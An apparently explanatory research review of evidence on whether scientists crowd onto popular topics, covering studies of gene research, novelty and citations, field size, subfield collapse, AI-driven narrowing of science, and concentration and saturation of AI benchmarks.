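Research on human genes is a good place to look for crowding because each gene is a clearly defined topic. According to *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, 5% of protein-coding genes account for half of the publications.

Lowery and colleagues tested their model of academic bubbles on 857,025 papers about genes published between 1980 and 2018. To measure a gene's importance independently of its popularity, they counted the diseases linked to it in genome-wide association studies. These studies search the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease, without starting from a theory about which genes matter, so famous genes have no advantage.

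A gene counted as understudied if it had fewer publications than the median gene when a paper on it came out. Only 23% of the papers dealt with such genes. These papers received about 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on better-studied genes of similar importance, a gap of about 7% relative to the average of 2.85. This estimate adjusts for the journal and year of publication, the class of disease and the scientist who led the research.

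The count of diseases is an imperfect measure of importance, so Lowery and colleagues used a second method. Many human genes have a counterpart in mice that biologists can alter to find out what the gene does. Genes with a counterpart have attracted more research. If having a counterpart affects citations only by increasing crowding, then the difference in citations between genes with and without one must come from crowding.

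The method estimates how much having a mouse counterpart changes a gene's popularity and how much it changes citations, then divides the second figure by the first. A counterpart makes a paper's gene about 1.5 percentage points less likely to be understudied. The published estimates imply that it also increases a paper's citations by about 0.16. Dividing 0.16 by 0.015 gives a penalty of about 11 citations for working on an understudied gene. Adjusting for who led the research reduces the penalty to 6.9 citations.

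Neither figure can be the average gap in citations per year, because even if papers on understudied genes received no citations, the other papers would average only about 3.7 a year. The figures may refer to total citations, or to an unusual group of papers whose genes became popular only because of their mouse counterparts. Calculating them also involves dividing by such a small number that any error in the citation estimate grows almost seventyfold. A version that ranks genes by how much research they have received gives a penalty of 0.25 to 0.45 citations per unit of rank, but Lowery and colleagues do not state how large a unit is. The direction of all these estimates supports a penalty for unpopular genes, but the simple gap of 0.2 citations a year is a better guide to its size.

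Mouse counterparts may also affect citations in ways other than crowding. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes tend to have evolved more recently and to be active in fewer tissues. Such genes are harder to investigate with standard methods, which often rely on related genes in other species. A mouse counterpart may therefore make better experiments possible, and these could earn more citations even without crowding.

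Other evidence on genes points the opposite way. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that, since 2001, papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. At times since 1990, papers on the least popular genes were three to four times more likely than papers on the most popular genes to be among the most cited.

The two results may be compatible, because Lowery and colleagues compare papers within the same journal. Suppose a surprising result about an obscure gene gets into a prestigious journal, where it receives more citations than it would have elsewhere but slightly fewer than other papers in that journal. It would count as a success when compared with all papers, but as evidence of a citation penalty when compared only with papers in its journal. The comparison of all papers may be more relevant to a researcher choosing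 a topic, since the choice of gene also affects which journal accepts the paper. But that comparison doesn't adjust for the skill of researchers who choose unpopular genes.

### Who works on popular genes

Lowery and colleagues found that senior researchers work on less crowded genes than other researchers do, as the team's model predicts for people with secure jobs. Scientists employed in the laboratories of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, also work on less crowded genes. There is only suggestive evidence that researchers outside the top ten universities do too.

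Besides job security, senior researchers have more experience and often an established laboratory, which may make a difficult gene less daunting. The finding fits the theory of citation herding, but evidence that the same people changed topics after their jobs became secure would be more convincing.

Practical obstacles may explain much of the concentration. Stoeger and Nunes Amaral (2022) argue in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* that it results mainly from physical, chemical and biological properties that made some genes easier to study before scientists had sequenced the human genome. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* also points to practical constraints, but notes that work on little-studied genes could put junior scientists' careers at risk. NIH grants for exploratory and innovative research showed nearly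 the same imbalance as the literature, so funding for novelty was evidently not enough to spread attention more evenly.

Researchers who join a popular topic also run the risk that someone else will publish the same result first. Stein (2021), in a doctoral thesis, measured the effects of losing such a race in structural biology, where a public database of protein structures makes it possible to identify races between teams. Teams that lost were only 2.5% less likely to publish, and although they got fewer citations, the harm to their careers was modest. If other fields are similar, the fear of coming second will do little to keep researchers away from popular topics.

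### Busy topics in other fields

Imel and Hafen (2025), in *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature*, tested whether papers in busy areas receive more citations. They took 53,080 papers from nine disciplines, published between 2000 and 2020, and mapped the abstracts so that similar texts lay close together. A paper's area counted as busy if its 16 nearest earlier neighbors were close to it. They repeated the analysis with five mapping methods, from simple word counts to language models.

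None of the five measures showed a clear link between how busy a paper's area was and how often the paper was cited. When word counts were used to measure busyness, papers in busier areas received slightly fewer citations per year, but the uncertainty was larger than the effect. The other estimates were also consistent with zero. Together, the five measures slightly improved predictions of a paper's citations, so a paper's surroundings carry some information, but the results don't support the idea that busy areas bring a large reward.

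However, the test covers only earlier papers, while citations come from later ones. Two topics may each have 100 earlier papers, but if 200 more then appear on one and only 20 on the other, a new paper on the first could be cited by many more papers. Imel and Hafen also could not adjust for the reputation of the author or the journal, and they did not ask experts whether the maps matched real similarities between papers.

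A topic's growth seems to matter more than its size. In *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, Wu (2025) analyzed the full text of 105,082 economics papers, measuring how much each differed from all earlier work and how quickly the research closest to it had been changing before it came out. Papers in fast-changing areas were significantly more likely to become highly cited, while distinctiveness brought only modest gains. The two qualities also tended not to occur together, so an economist who wants citations has some reason to choose a timely topic over an unusual one.

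Wu's finding is consistent with citation herding but does not prove it, because a topic may also grow quickly after a real discovery. To distinguish the two explanations, economics has no obvious equivalent of the number of diseases linked to a gene.

### Safe and risky projects

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied the trade-off between citations and the risk of failure in biomedical chemistry. They used nearly 6.5 million abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are connected once they have appeared in the same paper. A paper could then repeat known connections, make a new connection between known chemicals or introduce a new chemical.

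Repetition was by far the most common strategy. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the connections in papers were already known. This share changed little, even though untested connections outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Many of the untested connections may have been pointless or chemically impossible, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists were still missing opportunities.

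Published papers that took more risk received more citations on average. The last column of this table shows how often a riskier project would have to succeed to match the expected citations of a safe project, assuming for illustration that the safe project has an 80% chance of publication.

| Type of project | Average citations, if published | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known connections | 8.38 | 80% |
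| Makes a new connection | 11.00 | 61% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, and conclude that a scientist who wanted only to maximize citations would usually choose the safe project. But failed projects do not appear in publication records, so the researchers could not measure success rates. If riskier projects do succeed often enough, the same data would support choosing them.

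This reason for staying with familiar work differs from the one in the theory of citation herding. Here, a paper on familiar connections earns fewer citations than a paper on new ones, but it appeals to researchers because it is likely to get published. Giving less weight to citations would not make work on new connections less risky. A funder could instead support people through failures, or reward careful reports of ideas that did not work.

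Some scientists took more risks than the citation averages seem to justify. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new connections more often than typical scientists. Foster and colleagues suggest that the hope of exceptional recognition leads people to take such risks. Their data do not show how many others took similar risks and won no prize.

### The cost of changing field

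Researchers can follow a reward into a new field only if the move doesn't set them back too much. A team led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones studied such moves in more than 25 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025). They measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the scientist had cited before. A paper counted as high-impact if it was in the top 5% for its field and year.

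Of the papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest from it. The team calls this gap the pivot penalty and found it in almost every field and at every career stage. They also found it when comparing papers by the same person, so it does not arise merely because weaker researchers move more.

Papers on COVID-19 had a higher impact than average in 2020, and scientists from many fields turned to the subject. But the further they had moved from their earlier work, the less impact their COVID-19 papers had, so specialists in nearby subjects were best placed to benefit from the topic's popularity.

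The penalty can slow the formation of a crowd because it deters many researchers from moving to a new topic. It can also keep a crowd together after its topic has lost its value. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the study raised concerns that it had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving and that the rewards might come later. Wang himself describes the penalty as present "at least initially".

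*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply to doctoral programs outside their previous discipline face a penalty. There is only suggestive evidence that applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline avoided about three-quarters of it. Students who enrolled in a new discipline were less likely than other students to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact.

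*Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' early and late papers. Citations were more likely to increase for those who had changed direction more, and their average gains were larger. This need not contradict the pivot penalty. Scientists may be more likely to change direction when their first topic is going badly, so their citations could increase even if they still received fewer than specialists in the new field. The comparison also gives scientists time to become established after a move, whereas the pivot study measures the impact of each paper that departs from its author's past work.

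### Slow recognition of new ideas

If the most influential work is slow to attract citations, that would be one sign that crowding reduces science's lasting influence, because people judged on recent citations would have reason to avoid such work.

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) examined 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. They defined a paper as novel if its references included a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs from distant areas of research. Only 11% of papers had any new pair. They classed papers in the top 1% of their field on this measure as highly novel.

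Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the top 1% most cited than comparable papers without novelty. If 1% of ordinary papers reach that level, about 1.4% of highly novel papers do. Their citation counts also varied more. Wang and colleagues explain in a VoxEU summary that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited when citations were counted over less than three years, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to become more likely.

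The extra success of novel papers came from other fields. They were no more likely than other papers to be highly cited in their own field, where the people who decide on jobs and grants usually work. They also tended to appear in journals whose papers receive fewer citations in the first two years. An evaluator who relied on early citations and the journal's standing would therefore tend to undervalue novel papers.

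These findings are good evidence of delayed recognition, but they concern unusual combinations of references, not unpopular topics. A paper can apply an unusual method to a very popular topic or study a neglected one using only familiar sources. Citations from highly cited papers or distant fields are also only a rough sign of value to science.

Early citations are nevertheless a useful guide to later ones for most papers. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact*, analyzed 293,538 publications by authors in Italy and found that early citations helped predict the number received after 11 years. So did the number of people who had saved a paper in Mendeley, a program for organizing references. Earlier research they cite also found early citations to be strong predictors, especially in fast-moving fields.

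Both results can hold because highly novel papers are rare. If 99 of 100 papers keep roughly the same rank, early citations will predict later ones well even if the remaining paper rises from the bottom to the top. Missing that paper may still be a serious error if it is the one that matters most. Accurate prediction also does not prove that early citations reflect quality, since a paper with many citations is easier to find and may collect more for that reason. Sociologists call this advantage of already prominent people or works the Matthew effect.

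### Large fields and disruptive papers

Because citations measure attention, some researchers use a disruption index to ask whether a paper has changed the direction of a field. It starts from the idea that a disruptive paper replaces its sources, so later authors cite it alone. If later authors cite it together with its sources, it has probably built on them. The index is:

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

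F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its sources but not the paper. If F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60, the index is 0.2, and the paper counts as disruptive.

The index depends on how authors choose references as well as on what they have learned. Suppose authors start writing longer reference lists, and 15 of the 30 papers that would have cited only the new paper now also cite one of its sources. F falls to 15, B rises to 25, and the index drops to −0.1, although the paper has influenced the same work. Reference lists have grown over the decades, which is one reason researchers dispute claims that science has become less disruptive.

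In Wu's study of economics, distinctive papers were far more likely to be disruptive, while papers in fast-changing areas were slightly less likely to be. So the kind of paper that gathers the most citations differs from the kind that scores highest for disruption. Papers that were both distinctive and timely did well on both measures, but they were hard to produce.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) used the same index to study how fields change as they grow, analyzing 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They estimated that 49% of papers would have an index above zero in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27% at 10,000 papers a year and 13% at 100,000.

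Other results do not depend on the disruption index. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. In small fields, papers that reached the top 0.1% usually rose there over about nine years, while in the largest fields a paper typically got there within a year or not at all.

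Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Readers who can't keep up with new papers may judge them by their connection to famous ones, which encourages authors to stay close to established ideas. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention and none gets enough support to spread. Neither explanation requires researchers to choose topics for the sake of citations, so the harm could arise without herding.

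Field size may not cause the concentration. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider whether a young field tries many approaches until it settles on a productive one, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, success would cause both growth and concentration. The effect of field size remained when they adjusted for the passage of time, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out other causes. They also measure whole subjects, such as oncology, and some topics within an enormous subject may still be short of researchers.

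### Subfields that collapse

If researchers have crowded around weak ideas, attention to those ideas should eventually fall. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, looked for such falls in 28,504 biomedical subfields, using nearly 1.9 million papers and more than 80 million citations. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its drop in citations over two years was among the most extreme 0.5% of all the changes they observed. By this definition, 4,480 subfields, or about 16%, collapsed at some point.

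Kang and colleagues then measured how far each subfield's citations had spread beyond scientists closely connected to the original authors through collaboration. Of the subfields whose citations had spread least, 77.5% reached the age of 20 without a collapse, compared with 90.9% of those whose citations had spread most. The relationship remained after they adjusted for a subfield's size, growth and total citations. Spread to distant groups of people was a better predictor of collapse than spread to distant subjects.

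Two papers show the difference. A 2002 paper reported stem cells in the human heart that might repair damaged muscle. By 2007 it had nearly 500 citations, more than half its 2019 total, but its influence did not spread to more distant groups. Other laboratories could not reproduce the research, and in 2018 two Harvard institutions recommended that journals retract more than 30 papers from the same laboratory because they contained falsified or fabricated data. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack tumors, received 11.6% of its citations in its first five years. It gradually gained citations from more distant groups, and one of its authors later shared a Nobel Prize.

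The heart study involved misconduct, so it is not a typical case of crowding, although Kang and colleagues argue that honest findings can fail in a similar way. Subfields that collapsed had previously received more citations than expected, which is consistent with a bubble. But a subfield can fall a long way only if it has first risen, so the definition of collapse may explain part of this pattern. A fall in citations also doesn't prove that the work was worthless, because researchers may have solved the problem or found a better method.

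Evaluators can check where early citations come from, because citations from a close group of collaborators are a weaker sign of lasting influence than the same number from independent groups. However, more than three-quarters of the subfields with the least spread in the study had not collapsed after 20 years, so limited spread is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that a subfield will collapse.

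### AI tools and the range of research

The use of AI in the natural sciences seems to increase individual scientists' rewards while narrowing the range of research. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six fields, including biology, medicine and physics. They excluded computer science because they wanted to study the use of AI, not its development. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods.

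Papers that used AI received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. The differences in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they could not fully establish that using AI caused these differences.

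Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing papers on a map where similar texts sit close together and calculating how widely a sample spread. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than the same number of other papers. The range was narrower in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds", because many people work around one popular result without building on each other's findings.

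The sample also contained very similar pairs of papers that did not cite each other. These pairs suggest that some teams were duplicating work, but less strongly than they appear to, because the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them as pairs with one, and so was likely to include some closer matches by chance.

The narrowing seems to result from the availability of data rather than from citation herding. AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data and was almost unrelated to a topic's earlier citation impact or its priority for funders. Scientists seem to have chosen topics where their tools worked, much as players in the gem experiment chose the mountain whose contents they could see. If so, collecting new data on neglected topics might widen research more than changing how evaluators count citations.

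Papers can still be original when research covers a narrower range of topics and many of them address the same few problems. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) studied more than a million publications using measures that combine novelty with citations over three and ten years. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth on these measures. Applying existing AI tools was associated most strongly with unusual combinations of earlier knowledge, while adapting AI to a particular problem was associated more with new concepts.

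### How strong the evidence is for each link

The evidence on whether popular topics bring more citations is mixed. The gene study found a penalty of about 7% for unpopular genes after adjusting for importance, and in economics, papers on fast-changing topics did better. But across the biomedical literature, papers on less popular genes have received more citations, and the direct test across nine disciplines found no clear effect of working in a busy area. Any general reward for popularity is probably small and may depend more on whether a topic is growing than on how many papers it already has.

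The evidence that researchers move towards popular topics because of citations is weak. Attention is concentrated, and people with more secure careers work on less crowded genes. But practical obstacles explain much of the concentration in genetics, the availability of data seems to explain it in research that uses AI, and the pivot penalty discourages researchers from chasing rewards in distant fields. A stronger study would compare the same researchers' topics before and after their employers or funders changed how they used citations.

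The evidence that crowding reduces the lasting influence of scientific work is mixed. There is good evidence that highly novel papers are recognized late, and attention that stays within a close group is more likely to collapse. But for most papers, early citations predict later ones fairly well, and the studies of large fields can't separate the harm of crowding from the effects of age and success. No study of publication records observed what researchers would have done if they hadn't joined the crowd, so the size of the loss is unknown.

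## Publication and benchmark records in AI research

Records of AI research give more direct evidence on benchmarks than studies of genes or chemistry, because they show which topics researchers have moved to and which tests they use. But the field changed very quickly during the period they cover, so it is hard to tell crowding from a sensible response to new opportunities.

### Movement into AI

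Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, found that attention in computer science has narrowed since 2017. They analyzed 7.2 million papers published between 1990 and 2025 and chose ten keywords from each abstract, favoring words that were frequent in that abstract but rare in others. They then counted how many papers shared each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient of the counts for each year. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It had risen to 0.33 by 2025. Inequality in citations also rose after 2017, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, and then fell slightly.

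Over the same period, AI grew from 40% of computer science papers to more than 55%. This growth may explain much of the rise in keyword inequality, because the vocabulary of a growing subfield becomes more common. Lu and colleagues had no independent measure of a topic's value, such as the disease counts used in the gene study, so it is unclear whether AI's growth amounts to crowding.

The researchers labeled 3.7 million authors by the subfield in which each published most in a given year: AI, systems or theory. They counted a move whenever an author's label changed from one active year to the next. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81% ended in AI. No move can both start and end in AI, so at most 46.19% started there. Moves into AI therefore outnumbered moves out of it by at least 70,000.

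These labels are crude. Someone who writes two AI papers and one computer networks paper in one year, then one AI paper and two networks papers the next, is counted as having moved even if their interests haven't changed. The labels also miss a switch from testing models for harmful behavior to building mathematics benchmarks, because both kinds of work are in AI. The AI category includes research on hate speech detection and attacks that fool machine learning systems, as well as image recognition and language processing.

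Well-established researchers were the most likely to move into AI. The probability of moving peaked at the 82nd percentile of past publication output and at an academic age of 31.8 years. Academic age is counted from a person's first publication, so the peak seems to be closer to the end of a career than to the middle, where Lu and colleagues place it. This pattern fits poorly with the prediction that people with secure jobs herd less. Established researchers may have moved because they had the money and staff to learn new methods, or because AI had become useful for problems they already worked on.

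People who change subfield are only one source of growth. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided the credit for each computer science paper equally among its authors, so that the number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by their average output. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, nearly all the growth in papers came from an increase in authors. Within AI, broadly defined, the increase in authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth, a figure above 100% because average output per author fell slightly.

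A crowd of newcomers can grow without drawing anyone away from safety evaluation. The newcomers might have chosen safety evaluation if capability research had been less attractive, but a publication record can't show whether they would have. Not all of them were new to research, since most people who posted their first computer science preprint had already published elsewhere.

### Counting ideas by counting nouns

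Lu and colleagues also asked whether this concentration is using up the field's supply of ideas. They counted every distinct noun in titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun became "stable" in a given year if at least ten papers used it that year and at least ten the next. It "died" after three years without meeting that standard, though it could later revive.

The share of new ideas jumped after two breakthroughs, AlexNet and the Transformer, and declined after each jump. AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, started the boom in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Lu and colleagues argue that a stronger breakthrough draws in more of the field, which leaves less variety for the next breakthrough to build on.

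Nouns are a poor measure of ideas. Reward hacking would not count as a new concept, because "reward" and "hacking" were both old words when researchers began to study it. A new product name or fashionable synonym would count, even if it added nothing. Lu and colleagues found similar results when they counted phrases instead of single nouns. Counting phrases helps with the first problem but not the second.

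The ten-paper threshold also becomes easier to meet as the field grows. A word that appears in one of every 20,000 abstracts would be in 5 papers in a year with 100,000 papers and 25 in a year with 500,000. Some ideas may therefore be counted as new only because there are more papers. This bias would tend to hide a decline in new ideas, so it doesn't explain the declines that Lu and colleagues found.

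Their evidence that ideas run out more sharply after each breakthrough is weaker. They assumed that the number of active ideas follows an S-shaped curve:

n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, K is the room for growth, r is the speed of growth and t₀ is the year growth starts to slow. Two more numbers give the year a decline begins and its steepness. Lu and colleagues estimated all six separately for each period, but the period from AlexNet to the Transformer lasted only about six years. A curve with six adjustable numbers can fit six yearly observations closely whether or not the theory behind it is right. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion about large language models.

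### A simulation of peer review

Reviewers with similar interests could narrow the field further. Several major AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers, which spreads the work of reviewing but also gives prolific authors more influence. The rule is too new to measure its effect from real records, so Lu and colleagues simulated it.

The simulated field has 100 scientists. Five of them have almost the same interests and submit an average of 20 papers each per round. The other 95 have more varied interests and submit an average of 2. Three reviewers score each paper, and the top quarter are accepted. In one version, a scientist's chance of being picked as a reviewer is weighted by 1 + 3k, where k is the number of papers they have submitted. This gives a typical prolific scientist a weight of 61 and a typical other scientist a weight of 7. The five prolific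 scientists have about 31% of the total weight before the model matches reviewers to topics, compared with 5% without the rule.

Over 120 rounds, accepted papers clustered more tightly around the prolific group's interests when the rule was stronger. But this result depends heavily on how the simulated reviewers behave. They penalize a paper 7.5 times as heavily for being far from their own interests as for being low in quality, which the simulation represents as distance from the author's expertise. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of what could happen, not as a prediction. If real reviewers behaved this way, the rule would help safety evaluation where prolific authors were interested in safety and hurt it where they were interested in something else.

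### Researchers who kept to their topics

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) examines what happened to researchers who did not follow their field's shift to deep learning. The study covers 5,359 people who published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracks their papers there until 2022. For each year, Bao, Lu and Li used a language model to compare a researcher's new papers with that person's earlier ones and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. They call this score persistence.

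From 2013 on, more persistent researchers published more papers, but their papers were cited less. A ten-point increase in persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year. There was no sign of a citation penalty before 2013. The penalty stayed close to zero until 2015 and had grown to 2.8 percentile points by 2022.

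These are associations, and the one with citations is small. The full model, which also includes collaborators and past performance, explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year on average. Their citation rank was about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

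Researchers who moved away from their earlier work had a higher average citation rank, but the number of papers multiplied by their average rank was highest for those who stayed close to it. Whether moving benefited a researcher therefore depended on what an employer counted. Lim and colleagues found that promotion policies mention publication counts more often than citations, so many researchers may have had good reason to stay. People who had published a lot, and those in large or long-standing teams, changed direction least.

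Bao and colleagues also tested how much of the citation penalty came from topic popularity. Papers on topics that were becoming more popular got more citations, as the theory of citation herding predicts. But when they compared papers only with others on the same topic in the same year, about four-fifths of the penalty remained. Most of the penalty must therefore have another cause, such as old methods losing value or a difference in the quality of the work.

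These results seem to conflict with the pivot penalty, the finding that papers far from their authors' earlier work usually have less impact. Deep learning may have been an exception because it quickly made existing expertise less valuable. If so, a researcher's experience with capability benchmarks might be less of an obstacle to moving into safety evaluation when the field is changing quickly.

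### Concentration on a few benchmarks

The fourth link in the argument from crowding to neglect is that attention piles up on a few benchmarks. The Gini coefficient measures how far this has happened. Suppose that five benchmarks were used in the following numbers of papers:

| Benchmark | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 55 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The coefficient is the average difference in number of papers between two benchmarks, divided by twice the average number of papers per benchmark. Five benchmarks make ten pairs. A and B differ by 30 papers, A and C by 45, and so on. The ten differences add up to 240, for an average of 24. The average number of papers per benchmark is 20, so the coefficient is 24 / 40, or 0.60.

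In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) applied this formula to 26,691 papers listed on Papers With Code, a public catalog of machine learning research. They calculated a coefficient for each of 133 tasks, such as image generation. By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60, the same as in the example. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker for language tasks.

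The coefficient can rise even when researchers have not become more alike in their choices. Adding five new benchmarks to the table, each used by one paper, would raise it from 0.60 to 0.76 without anyone abandoning an old one. In a field that produces many new benchmarks, some of the measured concentration may come from those that few researchers adopted.

AI research produces many such tests. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision, also from Papers With Code. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among datasets whose first results appeared in 2018, roughly the most-used fifth were used in as many papers as all the others combined. Ott and colleagues estimate that the catalog includes only about a third of record-setting results,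 so some benchmarks have been used more than it shows.

Other data also show crowding. *DataFinder* (Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) identified the datasets used in 17,495 papers. In each of the four fields it covered, more than half of the papers used at least one of that field's five most popular datasets. In robotics, nearly half used a single dataset, KITTI.

Many researchers also use benchmarks made for other tasks. Koch and colleagues found that in half of the vision communities, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved data from another task. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. This borrowing could be a sign of herding, because a familiar benchmark makes a result easier to publish even when a less familiar one would fit better. It could also be practical, since researchers can often adapt a good dataset by adding new labels.

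Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most used datasets with 20 of the least used to find out what makes a dataset popular. The popular datasets covered more tasks, and 35% of them had a public leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading university or company, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Covering more tasks makes a dataset more useful, but the advantage of famous institutions may be a Matthew effect. It could also arise because those institutions build better datasets, and a comparison of 40 datasets can't separate the two explanations.

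Koch and colleagues also suspect a Matthew effect. They found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use. But large datasets are expensive to build, and some require data that few organizations have, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. So although there is strong evidence that researchers concentrate on a few benchmarks, there is only weak evidence that they do so because those benchmarks are popular rather than useful.

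These studies describe the field before chatbots became widely used. The most recent broad data come from *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract information from more than 100,000 papers at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers that presented datasets or benchmarks rose from 10.07% in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025, which implies an increase from about 1,700 papers to about 3,300, although the data for 2025 are incomplete. Xue and colleagues did not calculate a Gini coefficient, so it is unclear whether the new benchmarks have spread attention more widely or mostly gone unused.

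### Saturation and replacement

Even a very popular benchmark loses its value as a way to compare systems once it is saturated. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions and that a system answers 95% of them correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those that could have been asked, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.0097

This is about 1 percentage point, so a second system that scores 96% can't be reliably told apart from the first.

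Both systems answer the same questions, so researchers can compare them more precisely, question by question, but this doesn't help much. A gap of one point is five questions. Suppose the higher-scoring system got those five right, the other got them wrong, and the two had the same result on each of the other 495. If the systems were equally good, the same system would get all five right by chance one time in 16. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that chance is below one in 20.

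The standard error is smaller at high scores. It would be about 2.2 points at a score of 50% and less than half that at 95%. But when one system scores 50%, another can be 20 or 30 points ahead, whereas at 95% even a perfect system would lead by only 5. Errors in the answer key reduce the possible lead further. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, a system that answers everything correctly will score only 97%.

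Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores over time, from 654 benchmarks, into three groups. In 460, scores improved steadily. In 378, scores soon came close to their final level and then hardly moved. In the other 241, scores jumped after a long period of little progress. A flat curve does not prove that a benchmark is saturated, because the technology may have stalled or researchers may have lost interest. Progress can also resume after years of stagnation, as it did in the third group.

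Researchers often respond to saturation by making a harder version. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was designed to replace MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that had come to seem too easy and overused. Researchers also combine many tests into one benchmark. BIG-Bench has more than 200 parts, so a system that masters a few still has room to improve. Errors can also force a replacement, as happened with FrontierMath.

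In recent years, a large part of the field's attention moved to different benchmarks within about a year. Xue and colleagues found that the use of ImageNet, long the standard test of image recognition, peaked in 2022. From 2023, the number of papers using three tests of language models rose sharply. These were MMLU, which covers knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K and MATH, which cover mathematics. The figures count papers, not scores, so they don't show whether the newer tests could still separate the best systems. Researchers may keep using a benchmark after it is saturated because their readers know it.

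Popular benchmarks turn over faster than popular genes, which can hold researchers' attention for decades. The Gini coefficient can stay high even while the benchmarks at the top change. Researchers who switch benchmarks every few years do not lock the field into one test, but they may move from one capability benchmark to the next without considering safety.

### The case for shared benchmarks

According to Koch and colleagues, shared benchmarks have benefits besides making systems comparable. A well-funded institution can pay for a dataset that everyone else then uses, which lets poorer groups take part. Researchers can also agree quickly on whether a new method works, without waiting for peer review or for a theory to explain it.

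Shared benchmarks may also have made the whole field more productive. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) studied the history of AI research until 2021 through interviews, archives and publication data. In the field's first decades, researchers pursued many theories with generous government grants and little oversight, but rival camps could not agree on what counted as progress. Funding collapsed in the 1980s. US government funders then introduced benchmarks to see what their money was buying. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had the authority and resources to make benchmarking the norm.

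Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after this change, and largely because of it. With clear scores, researchers knew what to aim for and the field could absorb new people quickly. This account conflicts with the common belief that scientific progress depends on leaving researchers free to explore. It also casts doubt on treating concentration as a sign of crowding, because the extra attention may have been worth more than the variety it replaced.

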